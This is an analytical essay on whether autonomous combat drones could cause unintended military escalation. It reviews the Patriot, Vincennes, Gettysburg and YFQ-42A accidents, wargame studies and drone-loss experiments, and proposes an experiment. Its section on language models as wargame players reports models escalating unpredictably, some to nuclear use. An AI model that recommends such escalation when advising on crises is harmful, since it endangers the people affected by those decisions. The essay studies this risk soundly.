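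After the Tornado was shot down, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that somebody would check again before a battery fired. On 2 April, Patriot showed a ballistic missile that didn't exist, probably because of interference between radars. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Hawley thinks its seeker searched for the missile, found none and picked up the aircraft instead.

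An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he hadn't aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews did what they were trained to do. A person could technically have stopped this shot too, but only by realising within moments that an order to prepare had in effect been an order to fire.

Hawley had described these dangers in an unpublished paper in 1992, and a specialist on the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything. He cautions that his field is good at predicting what kinds of error will occur, but very poor at predicting how many or when. Designers of a CCA can therefore use his analysis to decide what to look for, but not to estimate the failure rate that flight tests leave unknown.

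### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system could track and classify targets and match weapons to them automatically. Captain Will Rogers gave the order to fire, about four minutes after the airliner appeared on the ship's radar.

Aegis altitude data correctly showed the aircraft climbing like an airliner, but crew members told Rogers that it was descending as if to attack. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, blamed mainly human error under stress. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported, from leaked findings, that the sailors had misread the radar data.

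*Machine Failing* reports that Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer RCA, had argued in the 1970s that the display should show how fast a target was climbing or descending. Without that figure, operators had to work it out in the middle of a battle by comparing readings from different moments. A second possible explanation is that Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who then asked about the old number would have heard, correctly, that the aircraft was descending.

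The 153-page official report refers to Rogers over 70 times but never mentions RCA. *Machine Failing* suggests this is because boards usually consist of military operators who don't want to implicate the senior officials who bought the system. However, the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci expected both changes to the Aegis displays and psychological testing for operators.

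The Patriot operator in the Tornado case believed a system that was wrong, whereas the Vincennes crew disregarded correct data from theirs. Telling operators to trust automation less would address the Patriot operator's error but might make errors like the Vincennes crew's more likely.

Rogers also seems to have looked for evidence that the aircraft was harmless rather than evidence that it was hostile, so missing information counted against it. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Rogers never got the "clear evidence" he thought he needed to establish that the aircraft hadn't come to join the fight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

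### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired two missiles within about a minute at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile shot down a jet, whose crew ejected just before it hit. The second jet accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it. Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third F/A-18 but didn't fire at it. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reconstructs these events from a 152-page Navy investigation.

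The ship's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles like those Yemen's Houthi forces had been launching. They believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The IFF system was faulty, and the people on watch didn't know it. Link 16, the data network that shares the positions of friendly ships and aircraft, had been down for about three hours earlier that evening. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and that a radar aircraft overhead was having radar problems. Gettysburg had operated with the rest of the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

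Gettysburg's captain decided to fire, so a person was in the loop. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* quotes the investigators, who found his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that people at several levels could have prevented the accident. After somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

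In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy attributed the accident to too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the strike group. It did not list equipment as a cause, but Navy officers told TWZ that the IFF problem wasn't limited to cruisers and that the Navy had spent over $55 million since the accident correcting faults in Aegis.

### The YFQ-42A crash of April 2026

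The crash of a General Atomics YFQ-42A on 6 April 2026 was the only one of these accidents to involve a CCA, and the simplest. According to General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), the jet had just taken off from a company-owned airport in the California desert, and nobody was hurt. The company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), dated 21 May, states that the aircraft was a total loss and that it crashed because the autopilot miscalculated its weight and centre of gravity. General Atomics changed the software, reviewed the accident jointly with the Air Force and resumed flying.

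An autopilot needs these two figures to work out how far to move the control surfaces. If its figure for the centre of gravity is too far forward, for example, it may move them more than necessary and pitch the nose too sharply. General Atomics hasn't disclosed which way the error went, where the wrong figure came from, or whether an operator tried to take over. Just after take-off, the aircraft would have been low, leaving an operator little time to do so.

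This explanation comes from the manufacturer, General Atomics, which was competing for a production contract at the time. No accident board report is public yet, but the one on the MQ-9 took over eleven months. The fault was in the autopilot, not the mission autonomy software, so the crash is no evidence about how a CCA chooses its tactics. It does show that the autopilot, which those tactics depend on, can also fail in a prototype.

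Rebecca Wasser of Bloomberg Economics expected the crash to have little effect on the competition. She told Defense One, in *General Atomics pauses drone wingman flight tests after crash*, that the Pentagon had relaxed some of its standards for operational testing.

### Why most alarms can be false

In each of the three shootdown cases a crew had to decide how much an alarming label was worth. The answer depends on how rare hostile aircraft are as well as on how accurate the label is. Suppose that one track in 1,000 is hostile, and that a classifier flags 99% of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 tracks, the results would be:

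| | Hostile | Not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tracks | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Flagged as hostile | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 flagged tracks are hostile, or about 9%. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

P(hostile | flagged) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

If the classifier caught every hostile track, the share of its flags that are correct would rise only from 9.0% to 9.1%. Reducing false alarms would help more, but their rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.011% before nine out of ten flags were correct.

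A second check helps much more if its errors are independent of the first. If every flagged track went through another test with the same accuracy, 98 hostile tracks and ten others would remain, so about 91% of the flags would be right. This is the reason for having both a classifier and IFF, and then a person as well. But an operator who approves every flag adds no information, so the figure stays at 9%. A broken IFF system that shows friendly aircraft as not responding also adds very little.

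The best checks use information the machine lacks. CNAS recounts how a Soviet warning system reported five US missiles in September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov judged that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm.

The calculation also shows how a crew can reason sensibly and still be wrong. If one track in ten is hostile, about 92% of the same classifier's hostile flags are right. Gettysburg was under attack that night, and its crew thought that no friendly aircraft were left in the air, which would make almost anything approaching a threat. On a peacetime patrol, if one foreign aircraft in 100,000 means to attack, only about one flag in 1,000 is right.

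Accident figures can also mislead. Patriot fired on friendly aircraft in two of its 11 engagements in 2003, or 18%, a rate Army investigators called unacceptable. (*Machine Failing* counts three friendly-fire incidents and 12 engagements, but Patriot didn't fire in the third incident.) Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft only once per 20,500 sorties. A Defense Science Board task force estimated that the 60 Patriot batteries in the field had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. A fault that appeared only once in a million observations would therefore be enough to account for both shootdowns.

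### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are "normal", meaning inevitable over a long enough time, though not frequent. They occur in systems that are tightly coupled and so complex that their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw. Such systems are also hard to manage, because failures that spread quickly require central control, but only people close to the problem understand it well enough to respond.

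Researchers who study high-reliability organisations reply that some institutions manage dangerous technology for years with very few accidents. Their examples include nuclear submarines, air traffic control and aircraft carrier flight decks. These organisations defer to whoever has the most expertise, study small failures and stay wary when all seems well. Hawley, who draws on both schools, writes that Patriot units didn't meet this standard in 2003 and still didn't in 2017.

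One way to choose between the theories is to ask whether anyone knew about the fault beforehand. The ghost missile that led to the F/A-18's loss fits Perrow's account fairly well, because it came from an unusual combination of radars, automatic mode and a well-meant safety measure. The Tornado's loss fits it less well, because IFF had performed badly in many training exercises and the Defense Science Board task force was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Gettysburg's IFF had also been failing for weeks. One wrong calculation explains the YFQ-42A crash, as the company describes it, without any theory about complexity.

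The Gettysburg case is awkward for the high-reliability school too. The school treats carriers as model organisations, but here an escorting cruiser fired on aircraft on their way to the carrier in its own strike group. The carrier's reliable flight deck didn't make the whole group reliable, because the two ships hadn't practised enough together and weaknesses on both combined when they had to coordinate.

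*Machine Failing* offers a third explanation, that many of these faults originate in development. One study it cites found that 70–90% of safety-relevant decisions in military aviation are made at the concept stage, usually long before operators see the product. By the time operators object to a display, changing it is too expensive. This explains Jaffe's missing altitude figure and the neglected IFF better than either older explanation. On this view, the Air Force's decision to give prototypes to the Experimental Operations Unit early improves safety, as long as the unit's complaints still lead to changes.

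Scharre's 2016 report agrees with Perrow that accidents are inevitable, so it concentrates on how much harm a failure can do before a person corrects it. Scharre calls this *damage potential*, and it depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the correction takes. He compares two weapons that home in on radars. A HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a pilot has chosen. A Harpy, a loitering munition, searches a wide area for over two and a half hours. The same targeting error would do more harm in the Harpy because it has more time and space to find a wrong target. A fully autonomous drone with several missiles would do even more harm.

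The people in the loop failed to prevent the Patriot accidents, which could count against human control, but Scharre argues that they kept two mistakes from becoming twenty because they noticed that something was wrong and stopped firing. The Gettysburg incident gives his argument some support. The crew fired two missiles in the five minutes that passed without a ceasefire order, while an automatic weapon acting on the same false information could have fired ten, at two a minute. The published accounts don't make clear why the crew spared the third jet, so this may have been judgment or luck.

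Scharre also identifies a risk specific to aircraft that return. Launching a Harpy is already a decision to attack, but a commander can send a drone on patrol before any fighting has begun. If the drone needs no approval to fire, he writes, the commander may have delegated "the decision to initiate hostilities itself". The Air Force's rule that a person must release every CCA weapon prevents this, but the rule could change and applies to only one side.

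High-reliability methods would transfer less easily to an encounter between rival jets. A carrier crew learns from thousands of landings with colleagues who all want them to go well. Encounters with a rival's autonomous aircraft may be rare, which would leave crews few real cases to learn from, even if they adopted the same wariness. The rival may also be trying to provoke a mistake.

### What kept the accidents from spreading

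None of these accidents started a war, but this is limited reassurance. The reasons differ from case to case, and most depend on things that two rival machines wouldn't share.

| Accident | What limited it | Would two rival jets have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | The victims were allies, and a common command took away the batteries' authority to fire | No |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Two governments had time to choose their response | Probably, but only after the first exchange |
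| Gettysburg, 2024 | One navy, and a radio circuit on which the victims could protest | Only if both sides had set up a channel and somebody was listening |
| YFQ-42A, 2026 | No foreign aircraft nearby, and the wreck was on home ground | No |

A lesser-known incident from 2003 comes closest to an exchange between two sides that misread each other. On 25 March, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot fired a missile that destroyed the radar. Nobody died. Pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. A single mistaken signal from an automated system was enough for a trained person on the same side to respond with force. The exchange went no further because both belonged to the same coalition, whose commanders could tell everyone to stop. If the radar had belonged to a rival state, its government would have had to decide whether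 the F-16 had started a war.

The airliner is the only one of the four cases with two opposing governments, so it deserves the most weight. It is also the one in which people had the most reason for anger. The first official American account made things worse. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists what Crowe got wrong:

| | Crowe's first account | Fogarty's finding |
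|---|---|---|
| Speed | Over 500 mph | 400–475 mph |
| Altitude | 7,000–9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Route | Outside the air corridor | Inside it |

Every error made the airliner look more like an attacker. Fogarty's report was dated 28 July. Crowe's endorsement, reproduced in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), is dated 18 August, more than six weeks after the shootdown. If the Iranian government had wanted to retaliate at once, it would have had to decide based on a false American account and its own suspicions.

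The United States and Iran never agreed on what had happened. President Reagan sent a note of deep regret without a formal apology, and Iran continued to call the shootdown reckless and unlawful, according to the encyclopaedia article *Iran Air Flight 655*. This supports the sceptics who expect leaders to contain a clash, because it shows that leaders can do so without agreeing on the facts. But Iran was worn out by eight years of war with Iraq and about to accept a ceasefire. A stronger state might have responded differently, and one case can't show how often leaders hold back.

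Deliberate shootdowns of drones are a closer guide than airliner shootdowns to how governments might react to a clash between two uncrewed jets, because no passengers would be at stake. But with no crew aboard, there would be fewer witnesses. The F/A-18 crews near Gettysburg saw the missiles turn towards them and could say afterwards who had fired. If a CCA with the YFQ-42A's fault crashed into a disputed sea while a rival's jet was nearby, the CCA's owner might need weeks to recover the wreck and rule out a missile.

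## What have wargames with autonomous weapons found?

None of those accidents involved two rival states' machines reacting to each other, so researchers have to stage such a meeting to study it. Some use wargames, in which players make decisions for opposing sides in a scenario and see the consequences. In the best-known game with autonomous weapons, a crisis between China, Japan and the United States ended in a missile attack on two fleets. Later games had better experimental controls and found less evidence that the machines caused escalation, but the machines also had a smaller role. Published accounts don't describe two flight programs reacting to each other in any of these games.

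### RAND's crisis in East Asia

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame. The report's lead author, Yuna Wong, explained the set-up in a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). The United States, Japan and South Korea were working together to counter a China that dominated East Asia, and all four countries had AI and autonomous systems. Wong's team wanted to know whether a crisis would escalate at machine speed if machines made decisions at that speed.

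The Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan published a step-by-step account of the game in December 2020. The game began with China declaring that it would impose its will on the region.

| Action | Result |
|---|---|
| A US cyberattack cuts a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision-support system | Little effect, because the carrier isn't very modern |
| Japan and the United States exercise near the disputed Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous | China watches |
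| China's AI sends one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port | The US side sees no point in it, and the blockade fails |
| China starts unrestricted submarine operations and uses AI and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port | An uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sinks |
| Japan and the United States send anti-submarine forces, and China shoots down their uncrewed aircraft | They sink a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths |
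| China launches a full-scale missile attack on the fleets near the islands | The fleets take casualties and withdraw, and China declares victory |

The US side said afterwards that it would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The foundation's account doesn't clearly support this, because no step in it depends on a machine acting before anyone could stop it. Misjudgement seems to matter more. China's AI chose a blockade so small that the other side couldn't interpret it, and China may have considered it safe to attack uncrewed ships and aircraft. Japan and the United States then decided this was unacceptable and killed a crew. These events fit the definition of inadvertent escalation, but none of them had to happen fast. RAND's conclusion about speed may rest on details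 the foundation left out.

The confusing decision also came from planning software, which the foundation calls "autonomous at rest", as opposed to drones and other systems that are "autonomous in motion". A CCA is more like the anti-submarine aircraft, which matter in the account because China shot them down. The account doesn't mention those aircraft making any surprising choices.

### Who decides, and who is in danger

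RAND explained the escalation in terms of whether people or machines made the decisions and which of them were on the battlefield. According to Sasakawa, Japan and the United States mostly kept people in charge and put machines in danger. RAND considered this safer because people can hold back, and losing a machine gives less reason to retaliate than losing people. China mostly did the opposite, letting AI make many of the decisions while its crews were exposed, which RAND thought made escalation extremely likely.

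The safer arrangement let China choose when to escalate, and the other side had to react. The US Air Force's rule that a person must release every CCA weapon resembles the Japanese and American approach. If forces using that approach keep losing the initiative in games, commanders will be tempted to give it up. According to the flash war argument, this is how human control would erode.

But the two sides also had different aims. The Chinese team had set out to impose its will on the region and might have escalated with human planners too, so one game can't separate the effect of the machines from that of the aim. Neither side's arrangement matches a meeting between two autonomous jets, where software decides how to fly and nobody on the scene is in danger.

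The players also used autonomy settings to signal resolve. Setting a ship's missile defences to fully autonomous is meant to show an opponent that nobody will hesitate before the ship fires. In the game, China responded only by watching. The signal may have deterred China, or China may have had no plan to attack those ships anyway. An opponent can't see the setting, so it has to hear about it and believe it, which is the difficulty Sacks described in his blockade. A commander who removes human approval to look determined also removes the safeguard that RAND thought made escalation less likely.

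Crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, according to RAND, possibly because killing a crew would put far more pressure on the crew's government to respond. Wong said her team had speculated about a world in which robots destroyed each other and nobody cared, but "it was a different game" after the first people died. Crews may therefore discourage an attack but worsen escalation if one happens anyway. Erik Lin-Greenberg's drone wargames examine this trade-off more directly. RAND also found that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones might not look like a weaker security commitment, which would matter to allies such as Japan.

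### What one game can establish

A single game can show that a sequence of events is possible, at least in the sense that informed people playing the roles produced it. It can also reveal problems nobody had thought of. Wong cites the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that even intelligent people can't list the things that haven't occurred to them. For example, a planner listing ways AI could start a war would probably not have included a pointless-looking blockade by one destroyer.

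This single game provides very little evidence of how often such a crisis would escalate. Even if only one game in 20 escalated this far, a single game would have a 5% chance of doing so. By the convention used earlier for clean test records, the result is therefore compatible with any rate from 5% to 100%. Different players might also have behaved differently.

The game also can't show that autonomous systems made the crisis worse, because every side had them. That would take a second set of games with the same crisis and ordinary crewed forces. RAND called its report exploratory and recommended more wargames, as well as evaluations of how escalatory new systems and operating concepts are. Six years later, the published aims of the CCA flight tests still don't include such an evaluation.

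### Games about winning the fight

In a second RAND project, which did not focus on escalation, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game about ground combat between American and Russian companies, units of roughly a hundred soldiers. They played a baseline game and then one with AI, as described in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*. The new rules covered remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles, as well as vehicles whose AI helped their crews understand their surroundings.

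Compared with both the autonomous and the crewed vehicles, the remotely operated ones had clear disadvantages that opponents could easily exploit. The rules included countermeasures such as jamming, so this result depends partly on how effective the researchers assumed those would be. Still, an air force that expects to lose its radio links has a practical reason to want aircraft that can continue without them, even if it would prefer to keep a person in control.

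The players used the robotic vehicles as armed scouts and often explicitly as bait. This makes sense once a battle has begun, because an enemy that fires at a robot reveals its position without killing anyone. On a peacetime patrol, the same tactic invites the other side to fire the first shot of a conflict, yet it would count as a success in a game scored only on military performance.

Tarraf and colleagues designed the experiment to help operators and engineers agree on what future vehicles should do, and the project produced no findings on escalation. The two sides were already fighting, so the players never had to decide whether to start. The simulations that Frank Kendall cited in July, in which pilots with CCAs beat pilots without them, also concerned who wins rather than escalation.

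### A malfunction near Taiwan

Another game made a weapon's failure part of a political crisis. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) reports results from 107 national security experts in 21 teams. In the fictional crisis, set in 2026, a US carrier group meets many small Chinese maritime militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. In a Hoover Institution player brief (2023), apparently for the same game, this encounter follows an unusually large Chinese bomber flight into Taiwan's air defence zone and a major US arms package for Taiwan.

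The teams advised the US president, who had told them to protect American service members first, then limit damage to the carrier group, and then avoid escalating the crisis. In the first move, each team chose a response and set rules of engagement for a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly told teams that the weapon's accuracy was high or low and that its crew was well or poorly trained.

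In the second move, every team learned that the president had used the weapon and that it hadn't performed as intended, killing members of the Chinese militia. The researchers then randomly assigned each team a scenario in which China wanted either to escalate or to preserve the status quo. They also had two language models simulate human teams playing the same game.

| What the researchers varied | Human teams | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
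|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon accuracy | A tendency, but not statistically significant | Effect | Effect |
| Crew training | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| China's posture | Effect | Effect | Effect |

The human teams responded to what China did, while the weapon's specifications made no clear difference. This fits the sceptics' view that political leaders manage a crisis by watching their opponent. But 21 teams are too few to rule out a sizeable effect of accuracy or training. Suppose ten teams had the accurate weapon and 11 the inaccurate one, and two of the ten chose to let it fire automatically. The difference would be significant at the usual 5% level (Fisher's exact test) only if at least eight of the 11 also chose automatic fire, which is 73% against 20%.

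Every team faced the malfunction, so the game can't show whether teams would have acted differently after an accurate shot that killed the same people. The game also couldn't produce a feedback loop between machines, because only the American side had the new weapon and the teams' choices in the first move didn't change the second move.

The 2023 CSIS game had a similar limit. Its players wanted more surveillance of the rival but worried that the rival's automated systems might misread the extra activity as preparation for an attack. The game couldn't test whether this would happen, because its organisers had scripted the rival's moves.

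CSIS's conclusion about the later rounds, after the rival had bombed an airfield and a naval base, was less reassuring. CSIS concluded that gaps in intelligence about a rival's algorithms make escalation more likely once limited fighting has begun. At that stage, a government would also most want to know whether the other side's jet had obeyed an order.

### Language models as players

Governments can run wargames with language models thousands of times, far more often than they can with human experts. *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment of this kind with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each game, eight copies of one model led fictional countries, and each copy chose up to three actions a turn from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated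 in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. The model that performed worst was the only one trained without human feedback. These models are now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

More recently, Kenneth Payne found that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of his simulations. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) cites that figure and describes a game that at first had very different results. League and Dawson both work at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. In their game, AI players ran two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a long border dispute.

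In the first version, the players set their own goals and avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red some tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again, without demonstrations. In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. They suggest that a game's objectives may cause the escalation, rather than the models or their training data.

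League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. If three runs with the objective all went nuclear and three without it all stayed peaceful, chance alone would put all three nuclear runs in the group with the objective one time in 20. If Red kept its new weapons in the third version, the escalation may also have required both the weapons and the objective. Their game also differed from Payne's in letting players make any move they liked instead of picking from a menu. They acknowledge that they don't know which difference mattered, and propose a few hundred runs of one model to find out.

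When Lamparth and colleagues added the president's three priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 chose to fire on Chinese vessels in about 17 more games out of every 100, with a 95% interval of 7 to 28. The last priority was to avoid escalation, but the model may have treated protecting American lives as a reason to shoot. The effect differed for GPT-4, which chose two hold-fire orders less often but did not choose any other action more often.

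A model that avoids aggressive moves doesn't necessarily produce a peaceful outcome. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), an AI council and a human council each played the US side in a Taiwan crisis, apparently once. The humans declined to use force to defend two outlying islands, but they escorted ships through a Chinese blockade and called an attack on a US satellite an act of war. China backed down against the humans but invaded Taiwan when it faced the more cautious AI council, so scoring only the American moves would have made the AI look safer.

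Running a wargame more times doesn't correct for a biased player. League and Dawson compare this to a butcher's thumb on the scale, which makes every reading wrong by the same amount however often the meat is weighed. In their Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier. Lamparth and colleagues found that simulated advisers rarely disagreed, and that describing them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A thousand games with such players would give a very precise estimate of how the model plays, but that may be a poor guide to how people play.

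Wargames with language models are an even poorer guide to flight software. A language model in these games reads a description of a crisis and chooses a national policy, with hours or days of imagined time between turns. The software in a CCA receives sensor data and chooses headings, speeds and radar modes within seconds. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, whom League and Dawson cite, blame the models' escalation on training text full of deterrence theory and nuclear strategy. An agent that learned to fly by reinforcement learning in simulated fights was not trained on such text. It may still be aggressive for a different reason, such as a scoring system that rewards it for getting into a firing position, but testers would have to fly the agent to find out.

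The language-model games are more relevant to what happens after a clash. If governments use such models for advice, a biased model could affect whether leaders believe the other side's explanation or send more aircraft. League and Dawson think teams of people and AI will probably make more of these decisions in future, so they want games to study how people use the advice as well as what the advice is.

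### A game that could answer the question

A two-stage game could test whether a meeting between rival jets is more likely to escalate when software flies them than when pilots do. A simulator would run the first few minutes, in which the aircraft react to each other. Teams playing the two governments would then respond to the result over several days of game time.

Before play, each side would write the rules for its own aircraft without seeing the other side's. The rules would specify how close the jet may fly to a foreign aircraft, when it turns towards one, how it reacts to a radar lock and whether it needs approval to fire. The organisers would load both sets into the simulator and let them interact, so that a feedback loop could form if the rules allowed one. Real mission autonomy software would be better, but its owners may not want to lend it.

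A control group would play the same encounter with pilots flying both jets in simulators. The patrol area, weapons and political background would be identical, and the organisers would assign teams to the two groups at random. League and Dawson point out that players in games are keener to act than real officials are, but if that bias is equally strong in both groups, it won't affect the difference between them. The organisers should also tell some teams to patrol and others to enforce their claim to the area. Otherwise they could repeat the problem with RAND's game, in which the side that relied most on machines also had the more aggressive aim.

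The organisers would have to publish a scale of escalation before the first game, so that nobody could adjust it to fit the results. For example:

| Score | Most serious event in the game |
|---|---|
| 0 | The aircraft separate without incident |
| 1 | A manoeuvre leads to a formal protest |
| 2 | One aircraft fires and misses |
| 3 | One side shoots down an aircraft |
| 4 | A government orders an attack on another target in the disputed area |
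| 5 | A government orders an attack on the other's home territory |

Deaths should be counted separately from the escalation score. If they raised the score, shooting down a piloted jet would automatically score higher than shooting down an uncrewed one, and the control group would look more dangerous before any government had responded. An average score would also be misleading, because a step from 0 to 1 is much less serious than one from 3 to 4. The main result should be the share of games that reach 4 or more, the point at which a clash between two aircraft has started to spread.

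Before each decision, players should also secretly write down how they expect the other side to respond, because otherwise they could easily convince themselves afterwards that they had predicted it. If the response scores higher than the players predicted, the organisers can record inadvertent escalation. If an aircraft fires without the approval its rules require, the organisers can record accidental escalation.

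The number of games is the main practical difficulty. Suppose that a share *p* of the control games spreads, and a share *q* of the games with autonomous jets. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

| Control games that spread | Autonomous games that spread | Games needed in each group |
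|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | About 17 |
| 10% | 30% | About 60 |
| 10% | 20% | About 200 |

For comparison, CSIS's *Report Launch* describes 26 iterations of a game about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, in which one of the main variables was how far China escalated. Comparing two groups of 13 games would probably detect only a very large effect. It could miss a doubling of the risk from 10% to 20%, which would matter a great deal to the governments concerned.

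Running the simulator thousands of times wouldn't remove this limit. If one pair of teams writes the rules and the simulator runs them 1,000 times, the results show how those two sets of rules interact but reveal little about what other teams would write. The organisers would still need many pairs of teams. Language models could help them find faults in the scenario cheaply before the experts arrive, but shouldn't replace the experts in the final count.

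American players writing China's rules would still be guessing. The organisers could ask officers and engineers from several countries to write different versions, then check whether the result depends on which version the American jet meets. If autonomous jets escalated more against nearly every version, the Air Force would have reason to change its own aircraft even without knowing the real Chinese rules. If the result varied widely between versions, learning more about the real rules could be more useful than another year of flights against simulated opponents.

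## Does losing an uncrewed aircraft provoke less retaliation than losing a pilot?

If a CCA goes down in a disputed sea after meeting a rival's jet, its owner loses an aircraft but nobody dies. Experiments by Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT and former US Air Force officer, suggest that people respond more mildly to such a loss than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. They also suggest that officers are more willing to send out drones than crewed aircraft, and more willing to shoot them down, so each incident may be less likely to escalate but there may be many more incidents.

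### Seven teams and one lost aircraft

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, hypothesizes that states retaliate more mildly for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft, which he calls "remote-controlled restraint". He argues that officials who lose a drone have less reason to weaken the attacker's forces or defend their country's reputation, because they have lost little. They are also less angry, and anger makes people accept more risk to get even. The hypothesis covers drones that replace crewed aircraft during a crisis between states.

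In *Game of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) ran seven wargames to test whether losing an uncrewed aircraft provokes less retaliation than losing a pilot. They took place at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard in autumn 2017. The 28 players all had military experience, and half had worked in air defence or drone operations. He randomly assigned them to teams of three to five, each acting as a planning cell in a US air operations centre. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response for a senior commander.

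In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia is in a territorial dispute with Dakastan, a US ally. A Katunian missile shoots down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage lands in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three read an otherwise identical scenario in which it was an MC-12 Liberty and its crew of four had died.

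None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike, while all three that lost a crew did. The drone teams preferred measures such as a diplomatic protest, a higher alert level or a show of force, and they joked about the loss. "Where do you bury the survivors?" one player asked. On a team that had lost a crew, an Army colonel said "the gloves are off". Two of the three teams that lost a crew also sent troops into Katunia to recover the bodies.

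Those totals make the contrast look slightly sharper than it was. Lin-Greenberg's doctoral dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019), reports that one drone team first agreed to destroy the missile site, then settled for a show of force. One of the teams that lost a crew planned to strike only if Katunian forces got in the way of recovering the bodies.

If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have planned strikes anyway, random assignment would put all three in the crewed group only once in 35 times, or about 3%. If we count only the two teams that planned to hit Katunian targets regardless of the recovery, the chance rises to one in seven, so the result could easily be luck. Lin-Greenberg accepts that seven games are too few for statistical inference and relies more on what the players said.

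Those discussions support much of the hypothesis, but the drone teams worried more about looking weak than he had expected. They held back because they thought a protest or a show of force would be enough to deter another attack. Their restraint is less reassuring than indifference would have been, because a second shootdown might have convinced them that a stronger response was needed.

### Is it the death or the empty cockpit?

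The wargame can't separate the effect of the deaths from the effects of other differences between the two aircraft, such as price. An MC-12 costs $17 million and a Predator just over $4 million, although the teams that lost a crew never mentioned money. Surveys helped to separate these effects. In October 2018, Lin-Greenberg asked 78 officers at two US Air Force colleges how the United States should respond if a rival shot down one of its reconnaissance aircraft in international airspace. Some read about a Global Hawk drone, and others about a crewed U-2 whose pilot had been killed, captured or rescued. He gave a similar survey to 1,609 members of the American public.

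The respondents chose from five options: no action, a diplomatic protest, economic sanctions, a show of force, or a limited airstrike on the missile site. The last two count as military responses in the table. The figures for the public combine versions with a weak rival and versions with a strong one.

| What the rival's missile did | Officers choosing an airstrike | Officers choosing any military response | Public choosing an airstrike | Public choosing any military response |
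|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killed the pilot | 57% | 81% | 27% | 47% |
| Led to the pilot's capture | 26% | 68% | 21% | 50% |
| Downed the jet, but the pilot was rescued | 32% | 53% | 16% | 36% |
| Destroyed a drone | 21% | 37% | 8% | 20% |

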